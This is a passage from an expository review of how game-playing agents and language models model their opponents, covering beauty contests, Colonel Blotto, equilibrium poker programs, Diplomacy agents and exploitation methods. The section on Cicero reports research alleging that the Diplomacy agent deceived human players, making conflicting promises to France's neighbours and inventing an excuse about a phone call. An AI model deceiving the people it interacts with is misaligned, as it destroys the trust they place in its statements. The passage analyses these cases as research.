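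Some results suggest that newer or larger models are better at modeling opponents. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that estimates of an opponent's strategy deteriorate more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest* (Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, 2026) found that larger models were better at tracking opponents' future moves in a repeated beauty contest. However, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared models with people in rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that models used familiar human habits more rigidly and responded less to changes in the game.

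In CHBench, each model's strategy barely changed from one opponent to another. This adds little to the evidence of rigidity, because all the opponents were language models with similar levels of reasoning, so there was little reason to adjust.

### Winning against people

Programs that follow level-k rules are easier to predict than people, who mix levels, change them between games and sometimes guess. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models in beauty contests against records of human players, using 1,000 test cases. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, each won 17% of their sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10% and GPT-5.4 8%. Whether these are good results depends on the group size, since ten equally skilled players would each win 10% on average.

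Knowing economics evidently isn't enough to win beauty contests. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 95.6% of questions from an international economics contest, compared with 78.4% for GPT-4.1, yet it won less than half as many beauty contests. GPT-5.4 may have guessed too low for a human crowd, which would explain the result, but win rates alone cannot confirm this.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to predict a person's next move from that person's earlier rounds in several economic games. The best model, Claude Opus 5, missed by an average of 17.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Across the benchmark's tasks, the leading general-purpose models reproduced only 53% to 70% of the spread in human answers. A model that underestimates how much people differ is at a disadvantage in any game where the best move depends on the mix of players.

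These are the most direct tests of modeling humans, and language models look less capable on them than on the tests with made-up games. High scores in level-k games seem to come mainly from calculating a response from stated rules and beliefs, and partly from memory when the game is famous.

### The Colonel Blotto tournaments

In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide equal resources among several battlefields, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) presented the game as an election in which each candidate divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever wins more states wins the match. No fixed allocation is safe, because an opponent who knows it can always beat it.

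The researchers held three tournaments in which every entry played every other entry once. The first had only human entries. The second added one entry from each of several language models, and the third had 207 human entries and 207 from 26 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In all, 222 people took part. Human entries took the top ten places in every tournament.

The obvious allocation, which the researchers treat as level 0, is an even split of 11 trips per state, with one left over. A level-1 player gives up one state and puts 12 trips in each of the others. Players give up another state at each further level, so a level-4 player concentrates on five, as did the entry that won the first two tournaments. The table shows how that entry would fare against two simple allocations.

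| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 4 | 13 | 3 | 17 | 21 | 3 | 21 | 5 | 13 |
| Even split | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Five states only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winning entry takes B, D, E, G and I against the even split, which is a bare majority. It takes E through I against a player who abandons four states, because 3 or 5 trips win an abandoned state and 21 trips beat the round number 20. Concentrating on fewer than five states is risky because a majority then requires winning a state with only a few trips.

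Spreading trips across more states produces bigger wins but not more of them, and a win counts the same whatever the margin. In the third tournament, human entries with seven strong states won an average of 5.58 states per match, compared with 4.86 for those with five. But after the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds, the five-state entries scored about 44 more match points than level-0 entries, while the seven-state entries had no significant advantage.

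In that tournament, 48% of human entries had five strong states, compared with 19% of the models' entries. The models also relied heavily on a few numbers, and 43% of their state allocations ended in 1, probably because 11 is the even split.

Humans outperformed language models on average, but four models beat the average human entry. Each match awarded one point in total, so the models' published averages imply that human entries averaged about 238 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and OpenAI's o3 268. Much weaker models, including some with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, pulled the models' average down to about 175. The required answer format also put the numbers before the explanation, so models that do not reason before answering had to choose an allocation before writing out any reasoning.

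People won without modeling their opponents especially well. The entry form told them who they would face, but they barely changed their allocations when language models joined. Dagaev and colleagues attribute people's success to rules of thumb that happened to work well against the other entrants.

### What people expect from a machine

People adjust to language models in the beauty contest, at least a little. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-person version for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Against the models, the average guess fell from 29 to 23, and the share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

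Students always faced people first, so some of the change may have come from having more time to think about the game. Without the session in which the relevant human contest came at the very beginning, the difference in average guesses shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros was similar in size but only marginally significant.

Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reach 0 by reasoning. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

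Both beliefs were wrong. The models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, each guessed 50, the level-0 number. ChatGPT justified its guess by citing the "centipede game," a different textbook game, which looks like garbled recall. The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because in a group of three any guess below 50 beats two opponents who guess 50. In a group of 20 where everyone else guessed 50, the target would be about 32 and a guess of 0 would lose.

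What a person believes about an AI system affects which of them can exploit the other. A Blotto player who knows that a model splits its trips evenly can put 12 in each of eight states and win all eight. Conversely, a person who expects a machine to cooperate can be exploited like the credulous defender in Crawford's landing example. The students in 2024 overestimated their model opponents, but someone who learned from those models that chatbots guess 50 would underestimate current ones.

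## Why could poker programs beat professionals without modeling them?

People won the Blotto tournaments without modeling their opponents especially well, and poker is a much stronger example of this. Between 2015 and 2019, programs solved the simplest form of poker that people play competitively and then beat professionals at the most popular one, using almost no information about the people they faced. They approximated a Nash equilibrium or used methods designed to do so. This approach works poorly in games that require cooperation, where researchers had to build models of people.

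### Why equilibrium play cannot lose

In two-player poker, a player who follows a Nash equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is zero-sum, an opponent who can't gain by changing strategy also can't make the equilibrium player lose more. One seat has an advantage, but players swap seats after each hand, so the advantage cancels out.

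In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player can only break even on average. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* points out that poker is different because some plays lose money against an equilibrium strategy. In a toy game called Kuhn poker, for example, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. Either may bet one more chip, and the other must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up the pot). If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Calling a bet with the jack always loses two chips, while folding loses one. An equilibrium player wins the extra chip from anyone who makes this mistake, without needing to notice it.

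Equilibrium play is safe, but some mistakes lose nothing against it. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player bets with every king and a third of jacks, and the second player calls with a third of queens. Suppose the first player starts betting with every jack. Against a queen, this bluff wins one chip two thirds of the time and loses two chips one third of the time, for an average of 0. Against a king, it always loses two chips. The overall average is −1, the same as not bluffing. A second player who noticed this could call with every queen and break even on those bets, but the equilibrium player still folds two thirds of its queens and loses an average of two thirds of a chip.

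### How a program finds an equilibrium

The poker programs computed their strategies with versions of counterfactual regret minimization, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different action. The program plays both sides of the game and repeats the following steps.

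1. Begin with a random strategy at every decision point. A decision point is defined by what the player can see, so situations that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards share one strategy.
2. For each action at a decision point, calculate its average payoff against the other side's current strategy, and subtract the average payoff of the current mixture of actions.
3. Multiply the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player tried to reach it. This "if" is why the regret is called counterfactual.
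4. Add the result to a running total R for that action.
5. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its positive total.

The last step is called regret matching. The probability of choosing action a is

p(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b)

where R⁺ is R if R is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all available actions b. If no action has a positive total, the program chooses at random.

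Take a Kuhn poker player who holds a queen and faces a bet. In round 1, the opponent bets with half of jacks and half of kings. Calling wins two chips as often as it loses two, so it is worth 0, while folding is worth −1. The player's current strategy, a coin flip between them, is worth −0.5. Calling therefore has a regret of +0.5 and folding −0.5, and because the opponent bets only half the time, the program halves both. (It would also multiply by the chance of being dealt the queen, which is the same in every round and so does not affect the proportions.)

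Only calling has a positive total, so the player always calls in round 2. Suppose the opponent now bets with every king and never with a jack. Calling then loses two chips, and the player regrets not folding.

| | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in round 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted regret in round 1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Strategy in round 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Payoff in round 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Weighted regret in round 2 | 0 | +0.5 |
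| Total regret | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 50% | 50% |

The strategies can keep changing as each side reacts to the other, so the program outputs the average of its strategies over all rounds. If both sides' average regret falls below a small number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from its average strategy while the other side keeps to its own. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

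In this procedure, the program plays only against its own current strategy, so no step refers to a real opponent. The same calculations produce bluffing, because opponents would always fold to a player who bet only with strong hands. A poker program can therefore mislead people effectively without estimating what they believe.

### Four programs and their opponents

Researchers measure poker results in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes. Professionals consider a win rate of 50 thousandths sizable, and a player who folded every hand would lose 750 per hand.

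| Program | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Average win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | Two-player limit | Website visitors | 3.56 million | 170 |
| DeepStack | Two-player no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit | 4 specialist professionals | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit | 13 professionals, 5 at a time | 10,000 | 48 |

All four played Texas hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with five shared ones. Limit poker fixes the bet sizes. Cepheus, announced in January 2015, essentially solved the two-player limit game after 68.5 days of computation on about 4,800 processor cores. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that a perfect opponent could win less than one thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. Someone who exploited that weakness perfectly for 12 hours a day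 over 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. Cepheus used no information about its human opponents, and its win rate ranged from 225 against the weakest fifth of regular visitors to 87 against the strongest.

In no-limit poker a player can bet any amount up to their stack, which makes the game far too large to solve in the same way. Programs had handled large games by grouping similar hands and allowing only a few bet sizes, which left weaknesses in their play. One such program, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands.

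DeepStack instead recalculated its strategy each time it had to act, using a neural network to estimate the value of positions further ahead. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes two records the program kept during a hand. One gave the probability that DeepStack would hold each possible hand, given how it had played so far. The other gave, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with it. Neither record changed when the opponent acted. DeepStack never estimated which hands the opponent was likely to hold, which is what a human player first tries to work out from a bet. Given the same cards and betting, it would have used the same strategy against all 33 professionals.

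DeepStack's win rate of 492 is the highest in the table, but its opponents were probably weaker than Libratus's. They were not specialists in two-player no-limit poker, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play. DeepStack's estimated win rate against those 11 was 394.

Pluribus played a fixed strategy and did not adapt to its opponents' habits. The professionals could learn its habits and each other's, because every player kept the same alias for the 12 days of the experiment. When Pluribus looked ahead, it considered that players might fold, call or raise more often, but it did this by varying its own strategy rather than estimating anyone's habits. In a separate test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Brown and Sandholm chose a fixed strategy partly because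 existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people's ability to adapt.

### What Libratus did with its opponents' bets

Libratus is the least clear case of the four because it did collect data on its opponents. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built it, the program analyzed opponents' bet sizes to find weaknesses in its own strategy, whereas most programs would have looked for mistakes in the opponents' play. The technical paper supports this account, with one qualification.

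The holes came from rounding. Libratus had prepared responses to a limited set of bet sizes. If it had prepared for bets of $100 and $200 and someone bet $150, it could treat the bet as $100 or $200, but the right response to $150 may be quite different. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm measured the danger in a small version of poker. A program that rounded unfamiliar bets could lose 1.465 big blinds per hand to a perfect opponent, compared with 0.119 for a program that calculated a new response. Libratus calculated new responses late in a hand, but it usually rounded in the first two of the four betting rounds.

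After each day of the 20-day match, Libratus looked for first-round bet sizes that the four professionals had collectively used often and that were far from any size it had prepared for. It calculated responses overnight and added those it had finished by morning to its strategy. The professionals were looking for weaknesses, so their bets showed where repairs would be most useful. But the new responses were equilibrium strategies, which would work against any opponent.

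The qualification concerns a second type of repair. Libratus normally included a standard bet size in the overnight calculation, so that the answer would not depend on opponents always choosing the new size. Sometimes it left the standard size out. Brown and Sandholm call this riskier "and even exploitative," and Libratus used the result only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time. That condition is a very simple opponent model, a count of how often the opponent chose the new size. They write that Libratus did not exploit its opponents "to a first approximation," which seems fair. The paper does not report how much the riskier repairs contributed to the win.

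### What a win reveals

A program that beats professionals may have an excellent model of them or no model at all, so winning is weak evidence of opponent modeling. Winning more from a flawed opponent than an equilibrium strategy can would be better evidence. Bowling and colleagues' tests on older poker programs show how much more there can be to win. The 2009 program Hyperborean would have lost 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand to an opponent who exploited it perfectly. Cepheus, which plays a near-equilibrium strategy, won only 19 thousandths per hand from it, about 4% as much. An evaluator who saw only that Cepheus won would not learn that Hyperborean had serious weaknesses or that Cepheus had barely exploited them.

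Winning at poker and reading opponents may be separate abilities in language models too, even though these models cannot run this sort of computation while they write an answer and so might be expected to rely more on reading opponents. In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 1,000 hands against each other and could keep notes between hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most, gaining 15,730 chips and finishing first in 14 of 50 sessions. Grok 4 had the highest score for reading opponents but came second, with a gain of 3,705 chips. That score combined how differently a model treated different opponents with other models' judgments of how specific its comments about them were, so it partly measured how well a model explained itself. The study is weak evidence because it included only seven players and no humans.

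### Partners who do not play like the program

The equilibrium guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players. If a third player makes an odd move, you can lose and someone else can gain. There may also be many equilibria, and players who each choose a different one can all do badly. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a spot on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so players who each choose an arrangement separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus won at six-player poker anyway, perhaps because poker gives players so little opportunity to cooperate.

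In cooperative games, misjudging people leads to worse results even with only two players. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues explained why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). An equilibrium program in a two-player zero-sum game does at least as well as expected if its opponent plays worse than the program assumes. But in a cooperative game, both players do worse if the program's partner plays worse than it assumes, or just differently.

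They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for a shared reward. Agents trained only with copies of themselves worked together very efficiently, but their scores fell sharply when their partner was a program trained to imitate recorded human games, used as a stand-in for a human player. An agent trained with a partner that always steps aside at the right moment gets no practice with one that stands in the way.

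The researchers then trained other agents alongside a separate imitation of human players. These agents did better with the stand-in and, on average, with real people in a study of 60 participants and five kitchen layouts. The imitation helped even though it was crude and could get stuck in one spot. It captured how people in general tended to play, without any information about the particular person in the kitchen. Both cooks benefited, so the kind of skill that might help a system exploit people can also make it a better partner.

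### Learning human conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines cooperation with conflict. Seven players control European powers and compete for 34 supply centers, and a player wins by holding 18. Everyone writes down their orders and reveals them at the same time. A player's units can support another player's attack, and it is very hard to win without such help. Players usually negotiate before each turn, but researchers first worked on a version called no-press, in which players can communicate only through their moves.

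An agent called DORA learned this version entirely by playing against itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that it was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did no better than average against six agents built from human data, and one of those agents lost badly against six copies of DORA. Each did poorly among the others because DORA had found a workable set of conventions that differed from the one people use.

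Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the self-play but added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained an imitation model on human games, which gives the probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a. The algorithm then looks for a strategy π that maximizes

average payoff − λ × D(π, τ)

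where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from the human probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the payoffs Q(a) are fixed, the best strategy chooses each action in proportion to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, although B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the formula multiplies B's weight relative to A's by e, or about 2.7, and the player chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, and the player almost always chooses B. A high λ describes someone who mostly follows human habits but is more likely to choose a good move than the imitation model alone would predict. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, modeled the other players with a range of λ values and used a low value for its own moves, so it planned for opponents who play roughly like people while choosing strong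 moves for itself.

Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Players' scores depended on their share of supply centers, and an equal split of the points would give each player 14.3%.

| Agent | Method | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% | 1 |
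| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull toward human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% | 32 |

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large, but 50 games per agent are too few to clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best people. In a larger experiment against other programs, the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot was tuned too closely to an imitation model that makes more blunders than people do. An agent that exploits errors its model makes but people don't will do worse than expected against people.

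These results are better evidence of opponent modeling than a poker win, because DORA provides a comparison trained without human data. Diplodocus also kept its ability to predict human moves as training made it stronger, while agents trained without the penalty became less accurate. But Diplodocus modeled players as a population. It had no information about who its opponents were and carried nothing over between games.

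### Cicero and the question of deception

*Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes Cicero, which Meta built after Diplodocus to play the full game with messages. Cicero predicted what each player would do from the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm related to the one in Diplodocus then used these predictions to choose a move for Cicero and a suitable move for the player it was writing to. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games wrote a message consistent with both moves. Filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much, and Cicero revised its predictions and plans as the conversation continued.

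Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022 and sent 5,277 messages to its human opponents. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the 82 people it played, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. The language model wrote its messages from the move Cicero planned to make that turn. A promise could therefore be honest when made but later broken if a new message or position changed the plan. Cicero could also hide its intentions by not mentioning them.

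Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues disputed the claim that Cicero was honest in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2024). In one of their examples, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help defend England if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that the attack could go ahead. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because the agreement with Germany came before the reassurance to England. In another game, Cicero went silent for ten minutes because of a technical failure and explained its absence by saying it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

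The messages were plainly false or misleading, so they count as deception under a definition based only on what the other player comes to believe. It is harder to tell whether Cicero planned the deception. Meta's paper acknowledges that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves in the current turn, and did not model how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. This makes it less likely that Cicero deliberately built trust over several turns in order to betray it. But its language model had learned from people who lie to each other as part of the game, so it could produce a convincing false reassurance by imitation. The girlfriend message almost certainly came from imitation. Cicero computed a planned move before writing each message, so comparing the two would settle many of the disputed cases, though not those involving promises about later turns.

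Cicero's success does not show that it was good at influencing people, either. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) organized about two dozen further games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but the researchers concluded that it won through strategy and had trouble with both deception and persuasion.

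## What does an agent gain and risk by exploiting a particular opponent?

Cepheus won only about 4% of what a perfect opponent could have taken from Hyperborean. An agent has to depart from equilibrium play to win more. Its exploitation gain is what it wins from an opponent minus what an equilibrium strategy would win from the same opponent. Against the rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time, always throwing paper earns 0.25 points a round and uniform play earns 0, so the gain is 0.25. Subtracting the equilibrium winnings matters more in poker, where an equilibrium strategy profits from many mistakes without the agent having to detect them.

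Researchers have found it harder to profit from exploiting a particular opponent than from playing an equilibrium strategy. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, still calls the effectiveness of opponent modeling in such games "quite limited." An agent has to learn the opponent's strategy from a few hands, often without seeing the opponent's cards, and it can lose heavily if it gets the strategy wrong.

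### Learning from hidden cards

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which describes how it expects opponents to play, and updates it after each observed action to get a posterior. A common prior, the Dirichlet distribution, works like a set of imaginary past observations. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors starts with two imaginary throws of each shape. After the opponent makes eight real throws, four rock, two paper and two scissors, the agent's counts are 6, 4 and 4, so it expects rock 43% of the time. The imaginary throws matter less as real ones accumulate, and a few dozen real throws are usually enough to suspect that the opponent plays rock half the time.

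In poker, the agent often can't tell which count to increase. In an example from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, the opponent is equally likely to hold a king or a jack and makes a big or a small bet. The agent's counts are 10 big bets and 3 small ones for the king, and 4 big and 9 small for the jack. It therefore expects a big bet with a jack 4/13 of the time, or 30.8%.

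Now the opponent bets big. If the agent sees a jack, the estimate rises to 5/14, or 35.7%. If the card stays hidden, the agent has to consider both possibilities. Big bets are more typical of the king, so the chance that this one came from a jack is only 4/14, and the new estimate is

(10/14 × 30.8%) + (4/14 × 35.7%) = 32.2%

The hidden card has cost the agent more than two thirds of what it would have learned.

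Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, apply the same reasoning to whole hands of poker. For any strategy β that the opponent might be using,

posterior(β) ∝ prior(β) × L₁(β) × L₂(β) × …

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and each L is the likelihood of one observed hand. If the players showed their cards, L is the product of the probabilities that β gives to the opponent's actions with those cards. If someone folded, L is the sum of that product over all the cards the opponent might have held.

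Southey and colleagues tested opponent modeling in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds that is small enough to solve exactly. Their agents drew 1,000 candidate strategies from a prior over opponent strategies and played matches of 200 hands. Within 20 hands, the agents usually gave one candidate most of the posterior probability, and they won more than an older program that relied on observed frequencies. But the researchers also drew the opponents from that prior, which they acknowledge is the best possible case.

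Full Texas hold'em has about 10^18 states, so a player almost never sees the same situation twice. An agent has to generalize, for example by guessing from one bluff that the opponent bluffs too often in other situations. Southey and colleagues had an expert describe possible opponents with ten numbers, including how often they bluff compared with an equilibrium player. Even with this help, the Bayesian agent did only about as well as the frequency-based program over 200 hands.

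That older program could come to predict that its opponent always had a winning hand, and start folding. When it folded, the opponent's cards stayed hidden, so it no longer got the data that would have corrected the mistake.

Luck also makes it hard to tell from the results whether a model is working. In two-player limit hold'em, winnings have a standard deviation of about 6 big blinds per hand. Johanson and Bowling (2009) note in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that it can take more than a million hands to detect a difference of 0.01 big blinds per hand with 95% confidence. Detecting a difference of 0.1 big blinds per hand would still take about 14,000 hands, but Southey and colleagues assume that a match against a person may last only two or three hundred.

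### Responding to a model that may be wrong

The obvious way to use a posterior is to play the Bayesian best response, which is the strategy with the highest average winnings across the opponent's possible strategies, weighted by their probabilities. Southey and colleagues also tried responding to the single most probable strategy, and to one drawn at random from the posterior. The random draw varies the agent's responses, which makes the agent less likely to get stuck on a mistaken one.

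For a single hand or round, the Bayesian best response is the same as a best response to the average of the possible strategies, so it can be a highly exploitable strategy chosen on very little evidence. If the rock-paper-scissors agent has seen only one real throw, a rock, its counts are 3, 2 and 2. Paper then has the highest expected value, at 3/7 − 2/7, or about 0.14 points. After this one observation, the agent will therefore throw paper every time, a strategy with an exploitability of 1. Its calculation includes uncertainty about the opponent's habits but not the possibility that the opponent will respond.

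In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured the losses from such mistakes in limit hold'em. They modeled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. The table shows how their response to a weak program called A60, and two alternatives to that response, did against A60 and three other programs. The numbers are thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the average covers all eight opponents in the test.

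| Strategy | A60 | A80 | PsOpti4 | CFR5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −442 | −620 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | −22 | −17 | −45 | +78 |
| CFR5 (near equilibrium) | +93 | +41 | +36 | 0 | +56 |

The best response to A60 won 23 times as much from it as the near-equilibrium program did, but lost to every other opponent. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though A60 is so weak that a perfect opponent could win more than twice as much from it as from a player who folds every hand.

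An opponent can also deliberately mislead the agent's model by playing very cautiously at first, waiting for the agent to adjust, and then becoming aggressive. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation* points out that this can start unintentionally. A player who gets bad cards for an hour will look cautious, may realize this, and can then exploit that impression.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can feign a habit without losing points on average while the observer is still watching and playing uniformly, since every throw breaks even against uniform play. Suppose the observer then switches to always throwing paper. If the opponent keeps up the 50% rock habit for another 100 rounds, it loses an average of 25 points. It can win them back in 25 rounds of scissors, and it gets a point further ahead with each additional round until the observer notices.

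### Restricted Nash response

The middle row of the table comes from a method that Johanson and colleagues designed to limit such losses. They imagine a modified game in which, before each hand, a hidden coin flip decides how the opponent will play. With probability p the opponent must follow the model, and with probability 1 − p the opponent can play freely. The agent doesn't see the coin. An equilibrium-finding program like those in the last section can solve this modified game, and the agent's side of the solution is the restricted Nash response. It maximizes

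p × (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (winnings in the worst case)

If p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy. If p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

The free opponent does as much damage as possible to whatever strategy the agent has chosen. If it played the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, it would never punish the agent for always throwing paper, so the agent would do that for any p above 0.

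Take the model of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Scissors does worst against it, so an agent that wants to lean toward paper should give up scissors first. The mixture mentioned earlier, one third rock and two thirds paper, earns 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 against the model. Its worst case is an opponent who always throws scissors, against whom it wins a third of the time and loses two thirds, for an average of −1/3. (An opponent who always throws paper does just as well.)

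| Strategy | Against the model | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One third rock, two thirds paper | 1/6 | −1/3 | p/6 − (1 − p)/3 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | −1 | p/4 − (1 − p) |

The mixture beats uniform play when p/6 > (1 − p)/3, which simplifies to p > 2/3.

Always throwing paper beats the mixture when p/4 − (1 − p) is greater than p/6 − (1 − p)/3. This simplifies to p > 8(1 − p), so p must be above 8/9. No other mixture does better than the best of these three. An agent that is 60% sure of its model should therefore ignore it, and one that is 80% sure should use the mixture.

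A simpler compromise is to choose randomly between uniform play and always throwing paper. If the agent picks always-paper a third of the time, it can lose at most 1/3, the same as the mixture, but it earns only 1/12 against the model, half as much. It earns less because uniform play sometimes throws scissors, the worst throw against this opponent. Johanson and colleagues proved more generally that, among all strategies with the same limit on losses, none earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

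In the poker test, p was set so that each response could lose at most about 100 thousandths per hand in the simplified game used for the calculation. The response to A60 won about a quarter as much as the best response did, but lost almost nothing to other programs.

The researchers also prepared responses to four programs and let a learning algorithm choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that none of the responses targeted, the restricted Nash responses won more than near-equilibrium play, while the ordinary best responses did poorly. Choosing among prepared responses needs much less data than building a new model, and it works if different opponents share the same weaknesses.

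*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation* argues that planning for an opponent who does the maximum damage is too pessimistic. If the model is slightly off, even a best response does only slightly worse than expected. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an error of less than one percentage point in each probability changes the expected result by less than 0.03 points. This argument is good when the errors come from limited data, but it doesn't apply to an opponent who is feigning.

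### Trusting each part of the model differently

Using a single p treats every part of the opponent model as equally reliable. In poker, an agent may have seen an opponent's first action thousands of times and the response to a late raise only once. Johanson and Bowling demonstrated the problem with a program similar to Orange, which plays slightly too aggressively. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the restricted Nash response easier to exploit and less profitable against the program it targeted. In situations the agent had never observed, its model predicted a call by default.

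Their alternative, the data biased response, uses a separate probability for each decision point. In one version,

p = P × n / (n + s)

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act at that point, P is the maximum confidence allowed, and s sets how much evidence the agent requires. If n is 0, p is 0, and the agent plays as if the opponent might do anything. As n grows, p approaches P.

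Rock-paper-scissors has only one decision point, so the formula sets how much the agent trusts the model after each throw. Suppose P is 1, s is 10, and the observed throws stay close to 50/25/25. The agent plays uniformly for the first 20 throws, until p reaches 2/3. It then uses the mixture until throw 80, when p reaches 8/9, and always throws paper after that. With s = 1, the value Johanson and Bowling used in their experiment, it would start to exploit the opponent after 3 throws and always throw paper after 9. That seems rash for rock-paper-scissors, although a lower P would keep the agent from always throwing paper.

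In tests, data biased responses were useful with 100 to 1 million observed hands, though the improvement from the first 1,000 was very small. Even the small samples were unusually informative, because each hand revealed both players' cards. Most of the data also came from games against a player who never folded and raised about half the time, which forced the target into situations it would normally avoid. An agent that played this way in a real match would learn a lot but lose money.

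### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted Nash and data biased responses limit an agent's losses but still allow some. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had conjectured that no agent could exploit opponents without risking its guaranteed equilibrium winnings, but they disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Jeary and Turrini, in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), describe this method as depending on gifts, which are mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

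The agent keeps a running budget k, which starts at 0. After each round it updates the budget:

new k = old k + (average result of its strategy against the opponent's action) − (value of the game)

The agent may use any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than its current budget, k. One version uses the budget as soon as it can, and another plays an equilibrium strategy until k is large enough to allow a full best response. In poker, the agent assumes that the opponent's unseen choices were as good as possible, so that it does not count its own good luck as the opponent's mistake.

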